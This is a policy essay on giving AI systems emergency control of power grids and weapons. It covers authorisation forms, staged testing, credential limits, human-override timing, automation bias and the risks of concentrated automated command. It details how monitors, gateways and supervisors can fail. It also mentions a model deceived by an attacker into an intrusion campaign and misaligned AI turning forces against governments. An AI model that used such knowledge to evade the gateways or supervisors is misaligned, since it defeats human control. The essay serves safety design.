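Together, these laws suggest eight conditions for emergency access. Five come mainly from the FDA's rules: the tests of necessity, alternatives and likely benefit, plus a narrow scope and a record of use. The other three come from the surveillance rules: a named official who answers for the decision, a firm expiry and a later independent review.

The authorisation below and the case it belongs to are invented. The night-shift manager in the grid's control room signs the authorisation at 02:45.

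| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Since 02:05, breakers at 11 substations have opened without orders. Staff at three of them have confirmed this by telephone. Operators cannot close breakers as fast as the intruder opens them. |
| No adequate alternative | Operators acting on the AI system's advice have fallen further behind since 02:20. Switching off remote control and sending crews would take five hours. Two hospitals have generator fuel for three. |
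| Evidence of likely benefit | This version of the system has come through 150 different simulated attacks without a serious failure, and has run beside operators for six months. |
| Scope | The system may open or close 40 listed breakers, and no more than four in any ten minutes. It may not change protective relays or its own limits. |
| Responsible person | The shift manager, by name, and a named deputy. Either can end the access. |
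| Expiry | 08:45, or earlier if the control-room data stop matching separate meters at the substations. Operators then take over from a written checklist. |
| Record | Software stores every command, the data behind it and the model version where the AI system cannot alter them. |
| Later review | The regulator's duty officer learns of the access at 02:45 and can end it. Independent engineers report within 30 days. |

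The entry on alternatives is the hardest to fill in honestly, as an attack in Ukraine shows. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the remote controls of three power distribution companies and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within about six hours without an AI system, by sending staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand.

Switching off remote control shuts out the intruder. If an AI system instead sends commands over the same network, the intruder may be able to block or change them. Officials should therefore approve request (b) only if the system has a separate path to the breakers and crews would arrive too late.

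Even then, somebody should question the figures. The invented entry assumes that two hospitals will run out of fuel two hours before the crews finish. If a tanker could reach both hospitals in time, that would be an adequate alternative, and the shift manager should refuse the request unless other people are in comparable danger.

Besides a time, the checklist's expiry entry should tell operators which switching sequences they have to finish and which they can abandon. Under the FDA's rules, a patient who has started on an unapproved drug may continue after the authorisation ends if the doctor finds it necessary, because stopping halfway can do harm. An AI system may similarly be halfway through restoring a district when its authorisation expires at 08:45.

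A shift manager could not write the whole authorisation during an attack. Engineers can write the entries on evidence, scope and records months earlier, and the regulator can appoint the reviewers. The manager could then dictate the facts of the emergency, the alternatives, the names and the times over a recorded telephone line in a few minutes. If nobody has filled in the evidence entry before the attack, the manager should refuse to authorise access.

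### From simulation to independent action

The evidence has to come from earlier use, and staged access can collect it without giving control to an untested system. Engineers widen the system's access in steps, opening each step only after the system passes a stated test. A power grid could have five steps.

The first step is simulation. The AI system runs a software model of the grid while engineers attack it, feed it false readings and cut its communications. The engineers count serious failures, such as blacking out a hospital or operating a breaker that is not on the list. They must define these failures beforehand, because they will be tempted to excuse too much if they see the results first.

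The next stage is shadow running. The system receives live data and records what it would do, but its output reaches neither the breakers nor the operators. Engineers then compare its choices with the operators' choices. When the two differ, the real grid follows the operator's decision, so engineers can't observe the result of the system's choice and have to simulate it. Most days on a grid are also quiet, so a year of shadow running may not include an attack.

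At the advice step, the test has to cover the operators as well as the AI. During drills, trainers can insert wrong recommendations and count how many the operators accept. If operators accept most of them, their approval will provide little protection later.

At the fourth step, where operators must approve each command, engineers should measure how long approval takes, how often operators reject a command, and whether they reject fewer as the shift goes on. Operators may reject fewer commands because the system is doing well, or because they are tired and have stopped checking. Engineers can tell which by inserting wrong commands during drills and seeing whether operators reject them.

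The last step is bounded independent action, in which the system operates breakers without approval, but only those on a list and within a rate limit and a time limit. This step should start with actions that people can easily reverse, such as briefly disconnecting a small group of customers who have agreed to it.

An AI system can be on different steps for different breakers. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that a machine's freedom to act should depend on what the action affects, and that a single setting for the whole system is too crude. He is writing about weapons and military networks, but the idea also suits a power grid. The AI could act alone on a line that feeds a few streets, need approval for one that feeds a hospital, and only advise on the main transmission lines.

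Oktenli also warns that steps which look harmless one at a time can add up to serious harm. Suppose three parallel lines supply a city and any two can carry the load. Opening any one is safe, but opening two would overload the third. A list of permitted breakers would not prevent this if it included the breakers for all three lines, so the limits have to cover combinations of actions too.

Moving back down the steps should be easier than moving up. A serious failure should return the system to simulation, and so should a new version of the model, since versions can differ greatly in how well they keep to their limits. Test results may also stop applying when the grid changes, for example when a utility adds a large solar farm, even if the AI system has not changed. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine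 security agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists risks that include models of an industrial process drifting over time and AI bypassing safety processes. Its advice to monitor AI performance continuously therefore matters as much as the first round of tests.

All this can easily take a year or more, and AI companies now release new models every few months. A utility that follows the steps will usually have a tested system that is out of date and a newer one it hasn't tested. In an emergency, people will argue for the newer one, and it may be better. But the shift manager would have no evidence for the form except the supplier's general claims, which contain little information about breakers. An emergency can justify switching on a step the system has already passed, but it isn't evidence that the system would pass the next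 one.

### Credentials that expire and accounts that raise an alarm

The scope on the form limits the AI system only if equipment enforces it. Engineers start from least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the permissions its task requires. For request (b), the AI system's account could read the meters it needs and send commands to 40 breakers. It could not create other accounts, install software, reach the internet or edit its own logs. These limits would also restrict anyone who stole the AI system's credentials, because a thief would gain whatever access the system had. The intruders in Ukraine got in with stolen staff credentials.

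Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the AI model to enforce permissions, because an attacker can mislead a model. He cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked attacker misled a model by presenting the operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into about 30 organisations. The intruder in the invented case could deceive the AI system in a similar way. A separate gateway that compares each command with a fixed list would block a forbidden command even if the deception worked. The gateway must be out of the intruder's reach, preferably on its own hardware.

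A thief who steals a six-hour credential can use it for up to six hours. It is safer for a server to cover the same period by issuing 24 credentials in succession, each lasting 15 minutes. When the shift manager withdraws permission, the server stops issuing them, and the AI system loses access within 15 minutes even if nobody can send it a message. The gateway can also block commands immediately.

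Oktenli proposes that a system abort a high-stakes action if authority for it has not arrived in time. This is a sensible default for a missile, but less so for a power grid. If a system has opened one line but not yet closed its replacement, stopping may overload another part of the grid. Engineers have to mark safe stopping points in each switching sequence and let the system continue only as far as the next one.

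Emergency access can be given through a "break-glass" account, which is set up beforehand but stays locked until an emergency. Hospitals use such accounts so that a doctor can open the records of an unconscious patient she doesn't normally treat. Unlocking the account alerts several other people, software logs every use, and staff replace the credentials afterwards. An official could still misuse the account, but other people would know it had been unlocked.

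These accounts lose their value if staff use them for convenience, which is likely where emergencies are common and nobody reviews the alerts. Someone also needs to read the logs for request (b) during the six hours, because even a perfect log would not help the grid if it were first read a week later.

### How many clean trials are enough

The evidence entry on the invented form lists 150 simulated attacks without a serious failure. How much this proves depends on how low the failure rate has to be.

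Let m be the chance that the system does grave harm in one emergency, as in the break-even test. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting n clean trials in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

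m ≈ 3/n.

After 150 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 2%, the limit in the earlier example of letting an advisory system also control breakers. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.6% takes about 500 trials without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of 0.6% would still get through 100 trials without a failure 55% of the time, so that result would hardly distinguish it from a much safer system.

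The last column below assumes that each trial simulates a six-hour emergency in real time, on one simulator running day and night.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time on one simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 25 | 6 days |
| 2% | 150 | 5 weeks |
| 0.6% | 500 | 4 months |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | nearly 7 years |

If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.6% takes about 790 trials instead of 500. Engineers will usually want to fix the failure, but the repaired system is a new version, and its trial count should restart from zero. Otherwise they could keep repairing and retesting until they got a lucky run.

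The trials also have to be independent. Suppose engineers run each of 50 attack scenarios ten times. If the system does much the same thing each time a scenario is repeated, the 500 runs provide about as much information as 50 trials, and the upper bound is 6% rather than 0.6%. Language models vary from run to run, so repeating a scenario adds some information, but testing a new one adds more.

The system has to qualify before the emergency. Simulators can run in parallel, and some can run faster than real time. In principle, 25 of them could finish 25 trials in six hours. But the access in request (b) would have been due to end by then, and engineers would still have to write the scenarios and check the results while the grid was failing.

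Drug regulators work on the same principle. The emergency procedure shortened the wait for the first covid-19 vaccine, but the FDA still had a trial with about 44,000 participants to judge before it authorised the vaccine in December 2020. US law also allows governments to position medical products before an emergency, as the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* describes. A utility could likewise install and test an AI system before any attack.

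### When the crisis is unlike the tests

Critics can object that the 3/n rule applies only to emergencies like the ones in the tests, and a real crisis may be nothing like them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how the performance of military AI can fall quickly outside the conditions in its training data, sometimes because of differences that a person would think irrelevant. One of its examples is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert.

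Testing can even make the problem worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain that developers who keep adjusting a system to one test setting may weaken it in others, including some that its training covered. A utility can partly guard against this by having outsiders write scenarios that the engineers do not see until the final test.

A rough calculation shows how serious the objection is. Suppose that a system has come through 500 trials and fails in at most 0.6% of emergencies that resemble them. Suppose also that one emergency in five is unlike any of the tests, and that the system fails in half of those. All these figures are invented apart from the 0.6%. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

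0.8 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10.5%.

Nearly all of this comes from the unfamiliar emergencies. Another 10,000 clean trials of the same kind would only lower the total to about 10%. An attacker who knows what the tests covered can also deliberately create conditions they didn't cover, which would raise the share of unfamiliar emergencies well above one in five.

Engineers can do more about unfamiliar emergencies than the objection suggests. They can widen the tests, for example by combining a cyberattack with a storm or with the loss of the control room's telephones. They can also make the authorisation valid only in conditions like those they tested. The invented form does this by ending the access early if the control-room data stop matching the substation meters. Engineers can also limit the damage from failures they did not foresee. A cap of four breakers in ten minutes works as well in an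 unfamiliar crisis as in a familiar one, because it does not depend on the AI system understanding what is happening.

An intruder could exploit the early ending of an authorisation by falsifying a few readings to get the AI system switched off. Operators would then have to run the grid without it, as they did before the authorisation, which is tolerable only if they still practise doing so.

Utilities don't require shift crews to prove a failure rate below 2% before operating breakers, so the fairest test puts crews and the AI system through the same scenarios. If experienced crews cut power to a hospital in 30 of the 150 simulated attacks and the system never does, a manager would need a good reason to refuse request (b), such as signs that the attack is unlike the tests. If the crews do about as well as the AI, the utility has no reason to connect the system.

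## Whether a human can override the system in time

Officials who grant an AI system write access will usually promise that a person can stop it if it goes wrong. For that promise to hold, four things have to happen before the harm does:

- the person notices that something is wrong;
- the person understands the problem well enough to know what stopping the system would do;
- the person has the authority to stop it;
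- the stop command reaches the equipment and takes effect.

A stop button takes care of the last requirement at most.

### A time budget for breakers and interceptors

Each requirement takes time, so an override has a budget:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time to harm

The time for an override is measured from when the system gives the wrong command. An operator who lacks the authority to act alone needs longer to decide, because they have to telephone a superior or get a second person's approval.

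In one invented example, the AI system opens the wrong breaker and overloads a neighbouring power line. In the other, it mistakes an airliner for a missile and assigns an interceptor to it.

| | Wrong breaker | Wrong interceptor assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Understand | 60 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Decide | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Transmit and take effect | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
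| Total | 105 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Time to harm | 10 minutes, when the line overheats | Launch after 10 seconds, impact after 30 |

The grid operator can override the system with more than eight minutes to spare, but the air-defence officer is 15 seconds too late to prevent the launch. She can still save the airliner with five seconds to spare if the interceptor can destroy itself on command and nothing distracts her.

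How long a grid operator has to override the system depends on which breaker it opens. If it disconnects a large power station, frequency may collapse within seconds, as it did in South Australia in 2016, too fast for anyone to react. Engineers can use the time an operator would have to decide which breakers the system may open, leaving out any that could do grave harm in less than, say, five minutes if opened by mistake.

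Under this budget, the invented authorisation for request (b) also has a flaw. It caps the system at four breakers in any ten minutes, but the system could open all four in the first second, long before the operator has understood the first mistake. Requiring at least 150 seconds between commands would give the operator time to deal with each one. The system could still operate 24 breakers an hour, but it could no longer operate several in quick succession, which might be needed against a fast intruder.

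These totals are single figures, but people's reaction times vary. An operator who averages 105 seconds may take four minutes at the end of a night shift, or when three alarms sound at once. Engineers should compare the time to harm with a slow response time, such as the slowest in 20 drills.

### How much a supervisor reduces the risk

Let c be the share of the system's grave errors that a supervisor catches in time. If m is the chance that the system does grave harm, as in the break-even test, the remaining risk is

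m × (1 − c).

A supervisor has to get through every step to catch an error, so c is a product. Suppose she notices 90% of grave errors, understands 70% of those she notices, decides to stop the system in 90% of the cases she understands, and acts in time in 80% of those. Then

c = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45.

She does fairly well at each step, but still misses more than half of the errors. An m of 2% falls only to 1.1%.

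The higher the value of c, the less testing officials will accept. If the limit for request (b) is 2% and a supervisor catches 45% of errors, the system alone could fail about 3.6% of the time and still meet the limit, and engineers would need about 83 clean trials instead of 150. But if the supervisor catches only 10%, the remaining risk is about 3.3%, which is over the limit. An official in a hurry has a reason to assume a high c, because it makes the form easier to sign. Engineers also have to avoid counting the supervisor twice, because the measured failure rate already includes operators' help if they corrected the system during the trials.

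### The Patriot shootdowns and the Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado sent no identification signal that the battery could read, and the battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence.

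According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held their fire. The crew had the time and authority to do so, but they did not recognise that the classification was wrong.

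On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile battery shot down a US Navy Hornet. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how an officer responding to a false missile track ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. The officer had given the order without knowing that the system would fire.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It noted that the system operated largely automatically and that the army trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. The board credited Patriot with successfully engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, though one of those successes was only probable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many batteries, even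 a very low error rate could lead to deaths.

The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 shows the opposite problem. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's Aegis system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members reported it descending towards the ship and identified it as an F-14 fighter.

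The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Aegis already had the right data, so a better machine would not have solved this problem.

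Neither case provides a value for c, because calculating it requires counting both the accidents and the occasions when a crew corrects the machine. Investigators study the accidents, but few people record the corrections.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experimenters can count both because they plant the errors themselves. Most of their work tests for automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it.

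In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each received 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Despite their training, these doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for those who got correct advice.

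Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested decisions closer to military ones. In two experiments, a total of 558 participants classified images from a simulated drone as showing enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. Participants usually changed their minds when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

An older experiment measured the two kinds of error separately. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor gauges in a flight simulator, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges were always correct and showed that the advice was wrong. When the aid did not flag an event, students who relied on it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid.

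These results don't provide a c for air-defence crews or grid operators. Students have little practice, and doctors reading written cases don't face the time pressure of an incoming missile. Experts may do better with their own equipment. But the results make it hard to assume a c of 80% or 90% without measuring it, and emergency conditions such as an unfamiliar system and a lack of time would probably lower it.

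Horowitz and Kahn (2024) offer some evidence on who should supervise the system. In a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, they found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to defer to it, while those with the most knowledge were better calibrated. A quick briefing on the night of the crisis might therefore produce a supervisor who defers to the system too readily.

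### The school strike at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, US air strikes hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. By October the Pentagon had not released its investigation, so most of what is publicly known about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg News.

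The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's account, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

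US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, helped them do much of this work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The article also reports that nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the Minab site.

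Officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* say that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The evidence on AI's part in the strike is uneven:

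| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| US forces used Maven and other AI tools in the campaign | Public statements by Pentagon officials |
| Maven shortened the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes | Unnamed people familiar with the investigation |
| Staff wrongly relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Claude helped to identify points of interest | Press reports citing unnamed officials |
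| An AI system chose the school as a target | No published evidence establishes this |

The claims in the last two rows are easy to confuse. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Claude worked alongside Maven but did not create targets directly. An official quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station, said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This fits the account of the neglected database better than an account in which an AI system acted outside human control.

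Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. If staff expected Maven to do this in February, they were relying on a check it apparently did not yet perform.

According to the published accounts, the override failed at the first step. Commanders had full authority to cancel the strike and did not have to launch the missiles within seconds. But a commander checking the targeting database would have found the same outdated classification that the software used. More time with the database might not have helped, but a brief conversation with the analyst who had noticed the changes could have saved the school.

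In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether a person had verified the target, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Hegseth later told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. His statement addresses who has authority but, like Cooper's assurance in March, leaves out how much time and information those people had. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

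The same gap was the main subject of a hearing before Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, covered in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time, and said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

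Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He wanted officials to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a given environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. A statistical system may produce very different outputs from slightly different inputs, which makes it harder for a supervisor to learn when to distrust it.

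The witnesses offered expert opinion rather than measurements of how often supervisors fail. Military Times also describes a review by the Pentagon's inspector general, released in May, that found problems in the department's work on civilian harm. Staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a data platform had ended, and a senior committee had stopped meeting. Cutting the staff who know which buildings are schools lowers a military's c, regardless of what software it buys.

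### Whether oversight is weakest when the stakes are highest

Some writers conclude that last-minute human control is the wrong safeguard for fast, lethal decisions. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that people become less reliable at correcting a machine as decisions get faster and more dangerous. They are stressed, have no more information than the system, and process it more slowly.

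Santoro gives the example of a white van that vague intelligence has linked to a threat in a combat zone. A soldier might judge the van by how it moves and how close it is to known fighters. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on an intuition that fatigue and fear may have distorted. To the objection that every battle is different, he replies that a situation too unusual for a model trained on a lot of data would probably also be too unusual for one person with a few seconds to think.

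Any rule for attacking vans involves a trade-off between missing threats and killing civilians. Santoro wants commanders, lawyers and political leaders to settle that trade-off beforehand, so that it doesn't depend on who is on duty. Operators would still watch the system for signs of a general breakdown, such as a drift in the kinds of targets it picks, but they would not reconsider each decision to fire.

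This argument is strongest for systems like the Phalanx gun, which has a narrow task and a well-tested rule. It is weaker where a person has more information than the system. Petrov knew that his superiors had rushed the Soviet warning satellites into service, and the analyst who studied Minab knew that the site had changed. Santoro limits his claim to operators with no more information than the machine. Governments can give operators more information by providing an independent sensor or a telephone line to someone on the spot.

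An operator can detect drift in an AI system's behaviour only over a series of decisions. If the system starts opening the wrong sort of breaker, the operator may notice after the third one. Watching for a pattern doesn't help if the first mistake brings down an airliner or misinforms a president about a nuclear attack.

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University defend a larger role for people. They accept that human judgement takes time but argue that the delay can improve discernment, especially about whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. They would give AI more freedom in gathering intelligence and require human approval for choosing and engaging targets. They also want every anomaly to produce a signal early enough for someone to respond "before consequence", which amounts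 to the time budget.

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, shares some of Santoro's doubts in *The End of the Loop* but draws a different conclusion. DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is in or on the loop, because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. For example, a driver who steers and decides when to switch on cruise control is in the loop, but is only on the loop if the question concerns the car's speed. The phrase also sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement. DiNapoli would instead require meaningful human control, established in several ways during a system's development and use.

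The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both want people to set limits beforehand. They disagree about whether a person should also approve each attack, which should depend on how much time that person has and what they can find out independently.

Santoro's argument counts against emergency access more often than for it. If safety comes mainly from decisions made during design, a system that officials connect in an emergency for a purpose nobody designed it for has lost its main safeguard, and an operator's ability to stop it can't replace months of calibration.

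### Forced delays and automatic pauses

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that US law require at least five seconds between an AI system's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Its author, Jacqueline Viteznik, bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. She reports that drivers need at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation, and that the gains taper off after about seven. For an upper limit, she cites research on identifying friendly forces, in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made performance significantly worse.

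The rule would exempt systems that shoot down incoming projectiles, because they must act too quickly for a human to intervene, and commanders could waive it for other systems. These exceptions mean the rule would impose little burden, but commanders would be most likely to waive it in an emergency.

Five seconds is also short for the work an officer has to do in that time. In the invented interceptor case, the officer needs 15 seconds just to understand the error. A driver resuming control can see the road, but an officer checking an AI recommendation may have to find out whether a radio signal really came from the ship in a satellite image. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Patriot crew engaged the Tornado less than ten seconds after detecting it, and acknowledges that five seconds might not have saved the aircraft. The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute,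 which strengthens that doubt because they fired despite having far more than five seconds.

Yet the same inquiry suggests that a delay is most useful when better evidence is on its way. Holding fire would probably have saved the Tornado, because new radar data would have corrected the classification. The length of a delay should therefore depend on when the next independent reading will arrive.

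Automatic pauses instead stop the machines when events pass a fixed threshold. The model comes from stock markets. On 6 May 2010, trading algorithms helped drive American share prices down so quickly that the Dow Jones index briefly lost more than 9%, and human investors made the fall worse by selling too. US regulators later found that a Chicago exchange had automatically paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised soon after trading resumed. Stock exchanges then introduced similar circuit breakers for individual shares.

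The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, co-written by a serving US Army officer, proposes the same for military AI. It warns that opposing AI systems could react to each other and turn a skirmish into a war before anyone understood what was happening. States would agree by treaty on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too fast, AI systems on all sides would pause or reduce their attacks but continue surveillance so that commanders could see what was going on.

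The paper raises the main objections to its own proposal. A financial exchange can halt every trader at once, but no one has that power over a battlefield. An aggressor could also take what it wants while staying just below the threshold for a pause. The paper's reply is that a defender may have to accept some local defeats to avoid a wider war, but few defenders would agree to that in advance. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since a state could secretly disable its own pause.

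Circuit breakers are much more practical for request (b), because one utility controls its own network and needs nobody else's consent. The gateway could stop accepting the AI system's commands if more than a set number of customers lost power within a minute, or if frequency left its normal range. The ordinary protective relays would keep working during the pause.

### When stopping does the harm

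Pausing an AI system is safe only if the equipment it controls can safely be left as it is. To restore a dead grid, operators start a power station that needs no outside supply, energise lines from it, and connect customers in blocks that match its output. If someone stops the AI system after it has energised a long line but before it has connected enough customers, the voltage on that line may rise high enough to damage equipment or trip the line again. If someone stops it just after it has connected a large block, before another generator has taken up the extra demand, the restored area may lose power again.

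Stopping an interception can do just as much harm. If an officer mistakes a missile for an airliner and destroys the interceptor in flight, there may be no time to fire another. Changing which interceptor targets which missile partway through can also leave two interceptors chasing one missile and none chasing the other.

Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what the system does if nobody answers. The right default depends on which mistake is worse and whether anyone can correct it later. On the grid, the system should stop at a safe point in the switching sequence. A ship's gun facing an incoming missile should fire unless someone stops it, because people on board would probably die if it waited. If the target is an unidentified aircraft near a civilian air route, the system should hold fire.

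A supervisor may also be wrong when the system is right. Let w be the chance that, in an emergency the system would have handled safely, the supervisor intervenes and causes harm as grave as the system's own errors would. The total risk is then

m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × w.

With m at 2% and c at 45%, having a supervisor reduces the risk only if w is below about 0.9%. If engineers improve the system until m is 0.6%, w must be below about 0.3%. The supervisor therefore has to be more careful about interfering as the system becomes safer. If the override only pauses the system in a safe state, w can be higher, because a mistaken pause does less damage than a mistaken takeover.

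People lose the skill of taking over when a machine does the work. On 1 June 2009, an Air France airliner's speed sensors iced up over the Atlantic, and its autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but one of the pilots pulled the nose up until it stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the crew had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

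Utilities can rehearse takeovers in the same drills that test whether operators reject wrong commands. Trainers should time each step, from the wrong command to the stop taking effect. They should also include false alarms, in which the system is right but looks wrong, because operators who are only rewarded for stopping the system will learn to stop it too often. After stopping it, operators have to run the grid themselves for an hour or more, because the emergency is still going on.

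Such drills produce the missing numbers. If operators catch 24 of 30 planted errors in time, the best estimate of c is 80%, but with so few drills the true figure could be as low as 61%. A cautious official would use 61%, which reduces an m of 2% to about 0.8%. A utility that has never run a drill should enter zero for c on the form.

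## Dividing control so that no single failure commits the force

A supervisor may catch most of an AI system's errors, but an obedient system will still carry out a terrible order from her or from someone who has stolen her account. Armed forces have a partial safeguard against such orders, because other people normally have to execute them and may refuse.

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove the safeguard that soldiers provide against corrupted orders. An order to take an island becomes thousands of smaller orders on its way down the ranks. Soldiers mostly obey, but they may question an order that doesn't fit what they can see, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. They can therefore stop a corrupted order at many points, whereas perfectly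 obedient machines would pass it all the way down.

Machines have begun to replace people at the bottom of the chain of command. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" concept, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, which replace pilots who could have hesitated. A drone mothership automates the next level up, since it can take a goal such as suppressing the air defences in a sector and work out each drone's part by itself. If this continued to the top, one person would command a fully automated force. Torges treats that as the extreme case, but thinks the danger grows long before it, as fewer people or machines control a decisive share of the force. A foreign hacker could then seize much of the force, an insider could use it for a coup, or misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their makers didn't intend, could turn it against the government.

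Control can become concentrated without anyone intending it, because each step towards it saves time or people. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced battle plans in less than a minute, and 97% of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable, though the vendor had prepared the data beforehand. The article favours smaller headquarters but warns that cutting too many people creates single points of failure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth plans to connect AI models to "every classified and unclassified network throughout our department", according to Energy Central's *It seems Grok will make our warfighting decisions from now on*. Without strict separation between the networks, one compromised model could reach many of them.

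Torges's argument is weaker where soldiers wouldn't have refused. When American troops massacred hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, many soldiers obeyed orders, though a few refused to shoot and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between soldiers and fleeing villagers. Still, a large operation needs so many people to cooperate that even occasional refusals can slow it down, and an automated force wouldn't be slowed in this way unless engineers designed it to be.

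### Coded locks and the two-person rule

Nuclear forces have faced a similar problem for decades, since a handful of people control overwhelming force. Their weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a lock that prevents unauthorised use can also jam when a legitimate order arrives.

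Torges sorts the safeguards that nuclear states developed into three kinds:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Nuclear practice | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force acts only on genuine orders | Authentication codes and coded locks | A genuine order that is disastrous |
| Containment | One compromised point reaches only part of the force | Separate squadrons, submarines and bombers | A flaw that all the parts share |
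| Soundness of command | Somebody checks the order itself | A second decision-maker, or refusal of unlawful orders | Deference, pressure, or a bad order that is lawful |

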